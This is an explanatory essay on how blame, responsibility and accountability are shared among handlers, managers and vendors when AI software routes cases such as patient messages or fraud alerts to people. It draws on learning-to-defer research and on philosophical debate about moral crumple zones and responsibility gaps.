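# Who Is Blamed When an AI Decides Which Person Handles a Case

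## How software decides which person handles a case

Hospitals, banks and public agencies often receive more cases than their staff can read closely, so many of them use software to decide whether a person sees each case, which person, and when. This sorting is called routing. The AI system that does it is the router, and the person who receives the case is the handler. When a handler gets a case wrong, complaints naturally name the handler first, although the handler had no say in the assignment. The dispute is over how much of the blame, if any, belongs to the handler and how much to the people who set up the routing.

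Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, for example, uses software that labels each patient's message to a doctor by category and directs it to someone who can answer it. Fierce Healthcare reported that a regional team of medical assistants or teleservice representatives, pharmacists and doctors answered 31.9% of more than 4.7 million messages before they reached a particular doctor's inbox.

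Suppose a man asks for a repeat prescription and mentions in the last line of his message that he has felt faint all week. The software labels the message a refill request and sends it to a pharmacist who has already handled eighty messages that day. She misses the last line and renews the prescription, and the man collapses. The mistake is hers in the sense that she had the whole message in front of her. But she did not choose the message, it was already labeled when it reached her, and someone else decided how many she would handle before it.

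### What a router decides

Whether a person sees a case at all often depends on a cut-off. In fraud checks, an alert model scores every application for a bank account, and only those with high scores go to human analysts. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tests two cut-offs, at which the model wrongly flags 5% and 15% of legitimate applications. A manager who moves from the first to the second triples the number of legitimate applications sent to analysts, without reviewing any applications personally. Software can also sort cases earlier. *Intuitive AI portal “drives” patients where they need to go* (2026), an article from the American Medical Association's news service, describes a Kaiser tool that uses a patient's own description of the problem to direct them to scheduling, a refill or a physician.

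When a case is handled is a separate choice from who handles it. According to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*, a triage tool at Southern California Permanente Medical Group helps set the order in which clinicians answer messages, and a central hub of clinicians takes on many of them. A message's place in the order determines how long the patient waits and whether the clinician reads it while fresh or at the end of a shift.

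Some routers also choose what information the handler sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks an expert and a source of extra information together, before anyone has seen that information. Each source has a fee, and the system uses a source only if the expected drop in errors is worth more than the fee. A fraud analyst might therefore decide a case without transaction details that were available but too expensive.

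Routing redistributes work more easily than it removes it. Duke Endocrinology set up a team of nurses to intercept all incoming patient messages. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, reports that the team spared the doctors but moved a substantial workload onto the nurses. People did the sorting there, but the result would be the same with software. Jennifer Manickam, a co-author of the Kaiser study, acknowledged in the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's announcement that the problem of high message volumes remained unsolved.

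All these choices follow from an allocation policy, which consists of the router's objective, its thresholds, the workload limits and the data behind its estimates. The policy setter is whoever chooses that policy, which may be the vendor, the organisation that uses the system, or a single manager who can change a threshold.

### Learning to defer

The main technical method for deciding between machine and person is learning to defer, which trains a model to identify which cases it should answer itself and which it should pass on. It grew out of rejection learning, an older method in which a model abstains when its confidence is low and incurs a fixed penalty each time. In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* that a fixed penalty doesn't account for the person who must decide after the model abstains, who handles some cases well and others badly.

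Their method starts from past cases for which the developers have both the correct answer and the expert's decision. Training produces a model that answers cases and a gate that predicts, for each case, whether the model or the expert will do worse. In use, every new case gets either the model's answer or a PASS, and after a PASS the expert's decision stands as the decision of the whole system. Write *m* for the model's expected error on a case, *h* for the expert's expected error on the same case, and *c* for the cost of asking the expert, in the same units. The router passes the case on when

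*h* + *c* < *m*.

Madras and colleagues prove that the rule reduces to rejection learning if *h* is the same for every case. The rule can behave differently when *h* varies. They give the example of a melanoma detector that does badly on tumours without pigment. If low confidence were the only criterion, those images would go to the doctor. The rule leaves them with the machine if the doctor is even worse at them.

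In the simplest version, the model gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and the developers fit two thresholds. The system answers no if the score is below the lower threshold, answers yes if it is above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. Setting the thresholds further apart sends more cases to people.

This matters for blame because the handler receives cases that the model would probably do badly on. If cases that are hard for the model also tend to be hard for people, her cases will be harder than average, and her error rate will make her look less skilled than she is. The rule also does not require her to be good at the cases she receives. An expert who errs on four in ten cases of some kind will keep getting them as long as the model errs on five in ten and asking her takes few resources.

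When there are several experts, the best one cannot take every case. Alves and colleagues, at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, split the job into three parts. A classifier estimates the chance that an automatic decision would be right. A "human expertise model" estimates the same chance for each analyst on each case, and it can learn this from records in which only one analyst looked at each case. An assigner then takes a whole batch, such as a day's alerts, and the number of cases each analyst can process. It gives each case to exactly one decision-maker, searching for the set of assignments with the lowest expected cost of error. Missing a fraud counts for far more here than bothering an honest customer, and someone has to set those weights. In tests with teams of nine analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average against the alternatives, but the analysts were synthetic,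 so the figure is weak evidence of what a real team would gain. In a real deployment, the system's owner would still have to hold an estimate of how often each analyst will get each kind of case wrong, and the method does not require the owner to show analysts those estimates.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, derive the general form of the best policy when each person or model has a fixed share of the work. The router takes each candidate's expected accuracy on the case, subtracts a "shadow price" for that candidate, and chooses the highest result. The shadow price is the expected accuracy lost on other cases by using up one of that candidate's slots. As the system runs, it rises when a candidate has received more than their share and falls when they have received less. A case may therefore go to a person whom the system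 rates as worse at it, because the better one has already had her share. If one colleague is better at everything, the weaker one still gets his share, and the policy gives him the cases on which his disadvantage is smallest. Each of those cases carries a little extra risk, which the policy setter accepted to get through the volume.

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes the simplifying assumptions of the early models, and some of it is purely mathematical. Developers cannot easily train a router directly on its number of wrong assignments, so they use a smoother substitute measure. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove conditions under which doing well on the substitute means assigning cases well.

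*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue for expert review. Its router passes a question from a language model to an expert only if the expected cost of a wrong machine answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected cost of making the queue longer. A question that would go to an expert when the queue is short may therefore be answered by the model without review when the queue is long. When the queue is full, no question goes to an expert. The router uses a confidence level, for instance how many of the model's repeated answers agree, and the state of the queue, but not the content of the question.

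That router learns whether the model was right only on questions that an expert has reviewed, so it starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and sends many questions to experts. Some early cases therefore go to experts partly to collect that data. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the experts always answer correctly. This simplifies the proofs, but it rules out handler error, so the question of blame does not arise.

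*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy depends on how many cases the router has sent her. Each of those cases adds one unit to her workload, and cases the machine handles add nothing. Her accuracy rises as she warms up and then falls. In one illustrative curve, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. The paper cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical load was about 50. In the paper's simulations, a router that accounts for the expert's running workload outperforms routers that treat her accuracy as constant.

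The curves are assumptions from the psychology of fatigue, and nobody measured them on people working under this router. But if accuracy does fall with workload, each assignment changes the chance of error on the next one, and the handler does not make the assignments. Zhang and colleagues criticize existing methods for treating human performance as static. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) also drops that assumption, using a pool of experts whose membership and reliability change over time.

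### When an AI agent gives out the work

In learning to defer, the designers fix the type of case in advance. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision, can itself decide how to divide a job and which part to give to a person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, counts this as one of three kinds of delegation that involve AI, along with people delegating to agents and agents delegating to each other. Its present-day examples are ride-hailing and logistics, where algorithms assign tasks, decide their order, and set the measures by which firms judge the workers. The paper cites research that links such systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs, and it says that current practice takes no account of the workers' welfare.

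The person at the end of such a chain may see only a fragment of the job. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable delegator can overestimate the recipient and assign a task that is too hard, and that people low in a hierarchy may keep quiet about a bad request. Their definition of delegation includes a transfer of responsibility along with the task, which seems too broad if it is meant to cover every case where software assigns work. A driver who accepts a fourteenth trip in a row takes on responsibility for the driving, but not for the decision to offer him the trip.

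### The moral crumple zone

The best-known term for misplaced blame around automation is the "moral crumple zone", from *Moral Crumple Zones* by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019). It describes the position of a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure although she had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the driver, whereas a person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

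Elish argues that the structure of the system steers the blame, which makes this more than finding a scapegoat. She observes that people who speak of "human error" generally mean the operator's error, not the designer's. Her evidence is a close reading of a few famous accidents, including a nuclear meltdown and an airliner crash, and their press coverage. This can show that the pattern occurs, but not how often. She also names an exception, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, whose overdoses the press blamed on the computer.

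Elish's operators supervise a machine, and when something goes wrong they have to step in at short notice, with poor information and skills that have faded from disuse. The handler of a routed case receives work from a machine and may judge it however she sees fit. The pharmacist, for example, had the message, the training and the authority to pick up the phone. Elish's argument therefore doesn't establish that every handler is a crumple zone. But the pharmacist had no control over how difficult the case was, when it arrived or how many other cases she had at the time, and these affect how likely a competent person is to make a mistake.

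One part of the argument does apply to routers. Elish notes that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands control back to the pilot in the way its certificate specifies, which leaves the pilot as the only component that can fail. Similarly, the router sent a refill request to an available pharmacist, as its specification required, so an inquiry that checks each component against its specification will find fault only with the pharmacist.

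### Blame, responsibility, accountability and liability

Arguments about such cases often go wrong because people use one word for four different ideas. Blame is the reaction of judging that someone did wrong and holding it against them. Moral responsibility makes that reaction fitting, but people can blame someone who isn't morally responsible. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish draws on, called it answerability. Liability is the legal duty to pay for or answer for a harm, and it can exist without moral fault, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

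The four can easily fall on different people. The pharmacist's employer may be liable while the patient's family blames her, and the manager who set the message quota may be accountable to the board without anyone outside knowing his name. Elish studies blame in American public opinion and leaves legal doctrine aside. But she suspects that blame affects the other three, through accident reports and through people who never use their legal rights because they believe they were at fault.

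Philosophers commonly hold a person morally responsible for an outcome only if the person could have affected it (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what was at stake (the knowledge condition). The "should have known" part matters a good deal in routing, because a busy organisation can fail to look at figures it already holds.

The pharmacist meets the control condition for the message itself, because she could have read to the end. Like anyone in her job, she knew that patients bury symptoms in routine requests. But the label led her to expect none here, and she may not have known how far her attention had dropped by the eighty-first message. The manager who set the quota never saw the message, so he had no chance to answer it better. He did choose the message volume, though, and he could have found out how many refill requests mention a symptom in the last line.

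## Does machine routing leave no one responsible?

The pharmacist and the manager who set her quota each have a partial excuse for the man's collapse. Blaming the software makes no sense, so it can seem that nobody is responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible but no one fittingly is.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) brought the idea into the debate about AI in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the ordinary practice of holding the operator responsible when a machine works as its manual describes, because the manual gave her control over it, and the manufacturer responsible when it doesn't. He argues that neither rule fits a machine that keeps learning in use, since its behaviour depends on what it has encountered since it left the factory.

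One of his examples resembles routing. An office tower's elevator system learns the building's traffic and tries to keep waiting times low overall. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will settle on the best overall pattern in the long run. But the system learns by trial and error, so mistakes along the way are part of the design, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one.

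Matthias asks only about the humans. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, deals with the machine as well. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and he asks whom a court should try for it. Unless the programmers were negligent, he thinks, they are not responsible, because a machine that chooses for itself will make some choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The officer who launched it did not control the choice either. And nobody can punish the machine, because punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer. Together the two papers give this argument:

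1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The people who build a learning machine cannot predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. The people who put it to use cannot do so either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible.
5. So when the machine causes harm in such a case, no one is responsible.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so he would keep autonomous weapons out of war. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must change its moral practice and laws instead.

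For routing, the argument goes like this:

1. A person is responsible for an assignment only if she had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The handler did not choose the assignment.
3. No other human foresaw this particular assignment.
4. The router cannot be responsible.
5. So no one is responsible for the assignment, or for the harm that came of it.

### Testing the premises

The last part of that conclusion does not follow. Sparrow's aircraft drops the bomb itself, whereas the refill message did no harm until the pharmacist made a decision. She did not choose to receive the message, but she is still responsible for what she did with it. Some handlers also have a say in whether they take a case. A pharmacist who can pass a message to a doctor without falling behind on her quota is more responsible than one who must handle every message herself.

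Sparrow does discuss cases where a person makes the final decision. In one, a fighter pilot sees icons on a screen, and software has identified which ones are probably enemies. If the software is wrong and the pilot fires, Sparrow doubts that the pilot is responsible, but he insists that someone must still answer for the software's part. The pharmacist's label worked a little like those icons, but she also had the man's own words, whereas the pilot has little else to go on and only moments to act.

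Her responsibility is better described as reduced. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, lists four things a human supervisor needs for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and fitting intentions. The list comes from Sterz and colleagues' work on people who oversee AI systems, but it is useful for handlers too. The pharmacist had the power to hold back the prescription, and nobody doubts her intentions, but the label misled her and fatigue probably weakened her self-control. Matthias also allows for reduced responsibility, saying that an operator with reduced control over a machine bears "less or no responsibility".

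It is harder to find anyone responsible if the pharmacist did nothing wrong. Suppose the patient had written only that he takes the stairs slowly these days. A careful pharmacist could read that and renew the prescription, but his own doctor, who knew he used to run up the stairs, would have phoned him. The harm then comes entirely from sending the message to the pharmacist. If routing produces responsibility gaps, they are likely to be in cases like this one and in cases where no one reads the message until it is too late.

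The argument then depends on the third premise. It is true in the narrow sense that nobody foresaw that this message would go to this pharmacist, but people are often responsible for harms when they could foresee only how often they would happen. Matthias dismisses this point in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about how well most elevators perform is no guarantee against errors. That seems too hasty, because we would still blame a man who speeds past a school every afternoon and eventually hits a child, even though he could not have known which child it would be.

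Matthias's example of a program that checks for lung cancer also counts against him. Its designers made it prone to false alarms because they thought a missed cancer was worse. Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best he could and is not responsible for a false alarm. He may be right, but this defends a choice the programmer made knowingly, and would not excuse a careless one. Whoever decides how heavily a router weighs each kind of error makes the same kind of choice.

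Sparrow has a better answer to the appeal to rates. He grants that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that miss their target, because the officer accepted that risk when firing. But he says this reasoning does not apply to weapons that really choose their own targets, by which he means machines that act for reasons, have something like beliefs, desires and values, and revise their beliefs from experience. Where a machine has little such autonomy, Sparrow says, it is merely a cause of the outcome, and if anyone is responsible, it is the person who deployed it.

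Routers built on learning to defer look much more like artillery. They minimise a cost function that someone wrote, within limits that someone set. Some keep learning in use, as the router of Saketos and colleagues does, but that router learns only how accurate the language model is, and its objective stays fixed. An AI agent that chooses how to divide up a job is closer to Sparrow's line.

Someone at the health system could therefore have found out that the label sends some ambiguous symptoms to pharmacists, and roughly how many. This doesn't settle which policy setters are responsible, or for how much. Schulzke answers that question for weapons in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* by looking at the whole military chain of command. A responsibility gap remains only if the handler acted well and nobody could reasonably have known even the rate at which the label sends ambiguous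 symptoms to pharmacists, as might happen in the first days of a new disease.

The fourth premise holds for these routers, though some philosophers would loosen it for other machines. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, mentions Christian List's proposal to treat some AI systems like group agents, such as companies, and give them a form of moral and legal responsibility. But unlike a company, a router has no money to pay the patient and no officers to answer his questions, so declaring it responsible would not help him.

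### When a gap becomes a crumple zone

A responsibility gap is easy to confuse with a moral crumple zone because both can involve a person who had little control. There is a gap when no one deserves the blame, and a crumple zone when someone is blamed who does not deserve it, whether or not someone else does. Suppose the manager ignored figures showing that refill requests often hide symptoms. The manager deserves blame, so there is no gap, but if the family blames a careful pharmacist, she is in a crumple zone. If nobody could have known about the hidden symptoms, there is a gap, but there is no crumple zone if the family blames no one.

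Misplaced blame and a responsibility gap call for different remedies. If the pharmacist was blamed but the manager deserves it, the blame can be shifted to the manager. In a gap, no one deserves the blame, so the useful questions are who pays for the harm and how to prevent a repeat.

People find a responsibility gap hard to accept. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), citing earlier work by Danaher, warn in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that such a gap can feed the desire for a scapegoat. Danaher adds, from psychology, that people tend to assume others had more control than they did. In Longo's account, designers defend themselves by saying that they built only an early framework, data scientists that they chose the best metrics, testers that the system met its requirements, and managers that they relied on expert advice. Even the operator can say that the system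 acted on its own. A handler cannot say this, because she read the message and made the decision. Her excuse is the weakest, so the gap becomes a crumple zone in which she takes the blame.

Sparrow described something similar twelve years before Elish's article. He expected armies to deal with the gap by declaring the commanding officer responsible, and he thought this would be unfair to officers who did not control the machine's choices. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility beforehand, with a "blank check". An officer who freely agrees to this could hardly claim later to be surprised by the blame. A pharmacist who clicks "accept" because her job requires it has neither that standing nor much choice, though organisations might be tempted to treat a handler's click as the same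 kind of agreement.

### Four gaps in one misrouted case

So far the question has been who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this question is too narrow, and they distinguish four responsibility gaps, each with its own causes. The original refill message, which mentions faintness in its last line, can illustrate all four if the clinic belongs to a public health service.

A culpability gap, the kind Matthias and Sparrow had in mind, exists when everyone who contributed to a harm has a legitimate excuse. At the clinic the gap is partial at most, since the pharmacist could have read the line she missed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about such gaps because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to take care, and because victims are less likely to get compensation. They also point out that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machine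 learning, because it is difficult to find a responsible individual when many people contributed, which is known as the problem of many hands.

The moral accountability gap opens when people cannot give each other the reasons they owe for what they do. They often owe these reasons even when no one is thinking of blame. If the man asks the pharmacist why she renewed his prescription, she can tell him. If he asks why a pharmacist read his message rather than his doctor, she probably can't, and the manager may not know either. Causes include opaque models and vendor secrecy. This is likely to be the most common of the four gaps in routing because it can open even when nothing goes wrong, as when a patient whose message reached the right person asks why it went there and gets no answer.

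A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, for example through a parliamentary committee or an ombudsman. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, drawing on work by Zouridis and colleagues, describe how software shifts discretion from officials who deal with the public to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms. At the clinic, a receptionist used to decide which messages were routine, and her supervisor could ask her why. Now a model applies the label, and the contractor that trained it does not answer to the public.

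The active responsibility gap concerns what people ought to do before any harm occurs. Some people who design, run or use the system do not see that preventing harm is part of their job, and others see it but lack the skill or motivation. At the clinic, nobody was assigned to read a sample of refill requests each month to see what the label had missed. The manager assumed that the vendor did this, and the vendor assumed that the manager did. This kind of gap contributes to a culpability gap later, because a manager who never looks at the figures can truthfully say that he did not know, although that does not excuse him if he should have looked.

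Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias's position fatalism. They prefer to design organisations and machines together, an approach called "meaningful human control". In Longo's account, this approach requires the system to respond to the reasons that make its task legitimate, and at least one responsible person or institution to understand its capabilities, its possible effects and their own part in those effects. For a router, that person or institution would have to understand how the system affects the handlers' workload as well as the cases.

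### Sceptics about the gap

Some philosophers, including Tigard, deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), he therefore argues against both pessimists who want to halt or scale back AI and optimists who want to bridge the gap. Danaher summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma: either people can trace the harm to a responsible human, in which case there is no gap, or they cannot, in which case it is a mistake to demand that someone be held responsible.

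The first half is right, and it shows that many supposed gaps in routing are not real, including those where a manager could have known the error rate. The second half shows only that it is a mistake to blame someone when nobody is a fitting target, so the family of the man who collapsed should not blame the pharmacist merely because they have found no one else. The man may still lack an explanation and compensation, and other patients may lack the assurance that anyone has a reason to be careful.

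Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks people who believe in such gaps to say exactly when one arises and why it would be bad. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap, and that a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. For routing, the question of when a gap arises has a fairly definite answer. It arises only if the handler acted well and no one could have known about the pattern of errors, which leaves a small class of cases.

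On the second challenge, Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms if its makers bring the failure rate as low as the technology allows and limit both the risk to each person and the total risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute, which is whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers do for bridges.

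The reply is partly persuasive for routing. It is hard to say how many symptoms a refill label may miss before its owner counts as careless. The demand about each person is also stricter than it looks. The method of Wu and colleagues keeps total expected errors as low as the workload limits allow, but a patient whose case goes to the weaker of two staff members may fairly ask why his case was sent there.

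Kiener (2025) argues instead that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. This fits the original refill case better than the idea of a responsibility gap, since the pharmacist, the manager and perhaps the vendor all have something to answer for. But a family could still blame the pharmacist alone for the whole harm, since hers may be the only name they have.

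Part of this dispute is older than AI, and studying routers will not settle it. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, connect it to long-standing disagreements about the reactive attitudes, such as the resentment and gratitude people feel towards one another. If being responsible just means being a proper target of resentment, then resentment without a proper target is a serious puzzle. If responsibility is a separate fact that resentment ought to follow, the family's resentment should fade once they learn that nobody was at fault.

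### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks some of them are an advantage. His argument is about tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two dying patients. Whichever she saves, she fails in her duty to the other, and she may feel guilty for years even if nobody could have chosen better.

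Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People tell themselves there was no real conflict, pass the choice to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt and often with other people's blame. Passing it on usually just moves the distress, as it did when Facebook hired content moderators to look at traumatic posts so that its users would not have to. A machine feels no distress, so handing it a tragic choice relieves people and causes less distress overall. But the relief lasts only if nobody then blames whoever handed the choice over, and Danaher welcomes this gap in responsibility.

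Rationing expert attention looks like a good candidate. Danaher says that many decisions about scarce resources are tragic, and Longo describes triage as a practice that distributes chances of survival and relief. Suppose forty patients write to a clinic one evening and the doctors can read only twenty-five messages before midnight, so fifteen patients will have to wait. It would be cruel to make a nurse choose those fifteen and then blame her for whatever happens to each one.

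But Danaher attaches conditions, and routing meets them badly. He would delegate only truly tragic choices, and only to a reliable system that deals with the moral trade-offs. The choice among the forty patients is tragic for the nurse at eight in the evening, but the managers who decided months earlier how many doctors would be on duty may have been thinking mostly about money. A router that minimises expected error also gives no weight to, say, a patient having already waited twice this month, unless someone adds that to its objective, and whoever does so makes part of the tragic choice.

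Danaher concedes that programming a trade-off can force people to state it openly, which adds to their burden. He answers that designers can leave the weighing opaque, and that this is sometimes better for tragic choices. For handlers, this opacity is probably the worst part of the proposal. A pharmacist accused of missing a symptom needs to show that the router gave her hard cases when she was already tired, which is difficult if the router is opaque.

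Danaher reports Di Nucci's objection that nobody loses responsibility by delegating. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide up their resources and it goes wrong, they are as responsible as if they had done it themselves. Danaher answers that delegation creates some moral distance. If two farmers take a quarrel over a field to an arbitrator, they have acted sensibly, and the arbitrator is responsible for the ruling. Danaher adds that nobody should be blamed for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place. The farmers are an awkward comparison for routing, though, because both agreed to the arbitrator, while neither the patient nor the pharmacist agreed to the router.

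Even if Danaher is right about tragic choices, the relief may go to the wrong person. The manager no longer has to decide which patients wait or who reads their messages, but the pharmacist still decides, under her own name, every case that reaches her, and people who have learned not to blame the manager can still blame her. Danaher is aware of this danger. He cites Elish's crumple zones as a reason not to rush into blame, and he discusses "agency laundering", in which people hide their part in an outcome behind a machine. His example, from Rubel and colleagues, is Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its algorithm after its system facilitated antisemitic ads.

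Danaher's safeguards are open deliberation before anyone delegates a choice, and social insurance funds that compensate victims without making any individual liable. Such a fund could also protect the pharmacist, but only if the matter ended with the payment. If the health service paid the man from the fund and then disciplined her, it would be letting the responsibility gap excuse its managers but not her.

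## Whether those who set the allocation policy can be held responsible

The router cannot be held responsible for the refill message, but people chose how it works. A vendor trained the model that produces the label, a health system bought it, and a manager set the pharmacist's quota. Each controlled different things and could have known different things, so they aren't all responsible for the same things.

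### Vendor, organisation and manager

The vendor chooses what the model learns to predict, which past cases it learns from, and which settings customers can change. The vendor can use test data to measure how often the label misses a symptom. If it has many customers, it may also notice a pattern that no single clinic could. It usually doesn't know how many pharmacists a clinic has on duty or how long they have been working.

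The organisation decides whether to use the router, for which messages, and with how many staff. It also holds the most useful records, since it can compare each message with what later happened to the patient.

The manager works within limits that others set. He can change the quota or a threshold, and he sees the queue every day, but he may be unable to hire anyone. If the health system has cut four posts and he spreads the work among the remaining staff as best he can, blaming him alone would make him the crumple zone instead of the staff below him. He would still be responsible for doing what he could, such as telling the directors that the quota had become unsafe.

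One company can hold more than one of these roles. Uber builds its own dispatch software and runs the service that uses it, so it has no outside vendor to blame for the software's design. Uber's website describes a system called Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch. If a new customer asks for a late-night ride in an area known for nightlife, the system may favour experienced drivers with a good record on such trips. That makes the system a router and the drivers handlers.

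### Knowing the rate but not the case

The manager's most natural defence is that he could not have known about the particular message that was missed. That does not excuse him if he could have known how often such messages would be missed, just as it does not excuse a man who speeds past a school. Suppose a clinic's pharmacists handle 100,000 refill requests a year, and one in 500 mentions a new symptom near the end. A rested pharmacist misses one in twenty of those symptoms, and a tired one misses one in five. A quota that keeps the pharmacists tired then leads to forty missed symptoms a year instead of ten. The manager can expect those thirty extra misses without knowing which patients they will affect.

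Organisations sometimes have figures of this kind. SFist (2025), relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that Uber's forecasts of sexual assault used 43 predictors, including complaints about a "creepy driver" and the number of bars near the pickup point. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that before disasters such as the Challenger explosion, people knew the hazards but did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. These cases can't show that most harms come with a warning, because they are famous disasters and investigators searched the files for warnings afterwards. But they are a good reason to check the files before accepting that nobody could have known.

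However, a policy setter who foresees a rate of harm has not necessarily done wrong. Uber said it did not block every trip that fitted the pattern because refusing all late-night requests from bars would leave many people stranded on the street. Any threshold lets some harm through. The policy setter is at fault only if another available policy would have done noticeably better without unacceptable drawbacks. The manager may have had no better policy available. But his defence fails if he could have moved the last twenty messages of each shift to the next morning without putting anyone at risk.

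### The handler's own act

The manager might also say that the pharmacist was free to read the last line, so she caused the harm and his quota was only part of the background. Lawyers call a step like hers an intervening act. Hart and Honoré gave the classic account in *Causation in the Law* (1959), where a later act cuts off an earlier person's responsibility if it is free, deliberate and informed.

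By that test, the pharmacist's mistake doesn't cut off the manager's responsibility. She never saw the line that mentioned the man's faintness, so she didn't decide to ignore it. Her lapse was also the danger that made the quota unwise. The manager can hardly use an ordinary mistake as an excuse if he made such mistakes more likely.

An arbitrator in California reasoned in a similar way in 2026. In the case described in CalMatters' *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (2026), an Uber driver stopped beside a freeway after one of his passengers was sick in the car. Her friend, who was drunk, wandered into traffic and died. The driver argued that the friend's decision to enter the road relieved him of responsibility, but the arbitrator rejected this, according to Outlook India's *Woman Killed After Driver Left Her On Freeway*. The later act was the victim's,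 and dispatch was not at issue, so the award supports only the general principle that a foreseeable reaction to a danger does not excuse the person who created it.

The defence is stronger when the handler does harm on purpose. A clinic that gives a nurse a normal workload does not make her more likely to steal a patient's medicine. Judges disagree about how far this protects a company. Advocate Magazine's *Liability in TNC (Uber/Lyft) sexual-assault cases* describes a California state judge who held that Uber could never be liable for a driver's intentional wrong, and a federal judge who held that it could be, because it carries the public. Even the state judge let claims about Uber's own negligence continue, so a driver's crime doesn't settle whether the company was careless in sending him.

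### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government decisions, named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He would ask of each person whether something they did or failed to do contributed to the outcome, and whether they have an excuse such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejects blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person could know or change, and blaming the whole institution, because that holds no individual responsible.

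Nissenbaum extended the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), because teams build software partly from other people's components. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning a program while disclaiming liability for it.

Thompson's questions can be answered for the refill message. Suppose a designer at the vendor never tested the label on messages with two topics, a buyer at the health system skipped the trial period, and the manager set the quota too high. Each can say that the harm would probably have happened anyway because of the other two, and each may be right. But accepting that excuse would clear all three, even though the man would have been fine if they had all done their jobs.

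Responsibility is harder to assign if each choice was reasonable on its own. Kroll and colleagues stress that components can interact to cause accidents even when each one works as specified. For example, the label might be accurate and the quota normal for the profession, but the label might lead pharmacists to read faster than they used to. Neither the designer nor the manager would see this from their own work. The organisation could see it by giving someone the job of looking, so it is mainly responsible if nobody looks. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts and traceable processes, and they criticise approaches that shift the control of risk onto operators and users.

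### A rule nobody wrote

Nobody at the clinic wrote a rule to send ambiguous symptoms to pharmacists. The model learned the pattern from past messages, so the policy setters may say the rule is not theirs.

People decide what a router learns from and how it uses the result. Uber's *US Algorithmic Transparency 2026* (2026) explains that fixed logic limits the choice to available drivers, while learned predictions, such as travel times, influence which of them gets the offer. Someone decided that travel time should count, even though no programmer wrote down the travel time for each trip.

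Kroll and colleagues retell a case from American health care in which a model helped decide which high-risk patients received extra care. Its designers wanted to identify the sickest patients and used each patient's health costs as a stand-in for sickness. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Nobody programmed it to do so, and the designers were actively worried about bias. Still, the error came from the target they had chosen, and they could have checked that target against a direct measure of illness.

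Those who set the policy have some excuse when a router learns something that no reasonable test would have revealed. That excuse weakens the longer the router runs, because the organisation collects data on outcomes that show what the router learned.

### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

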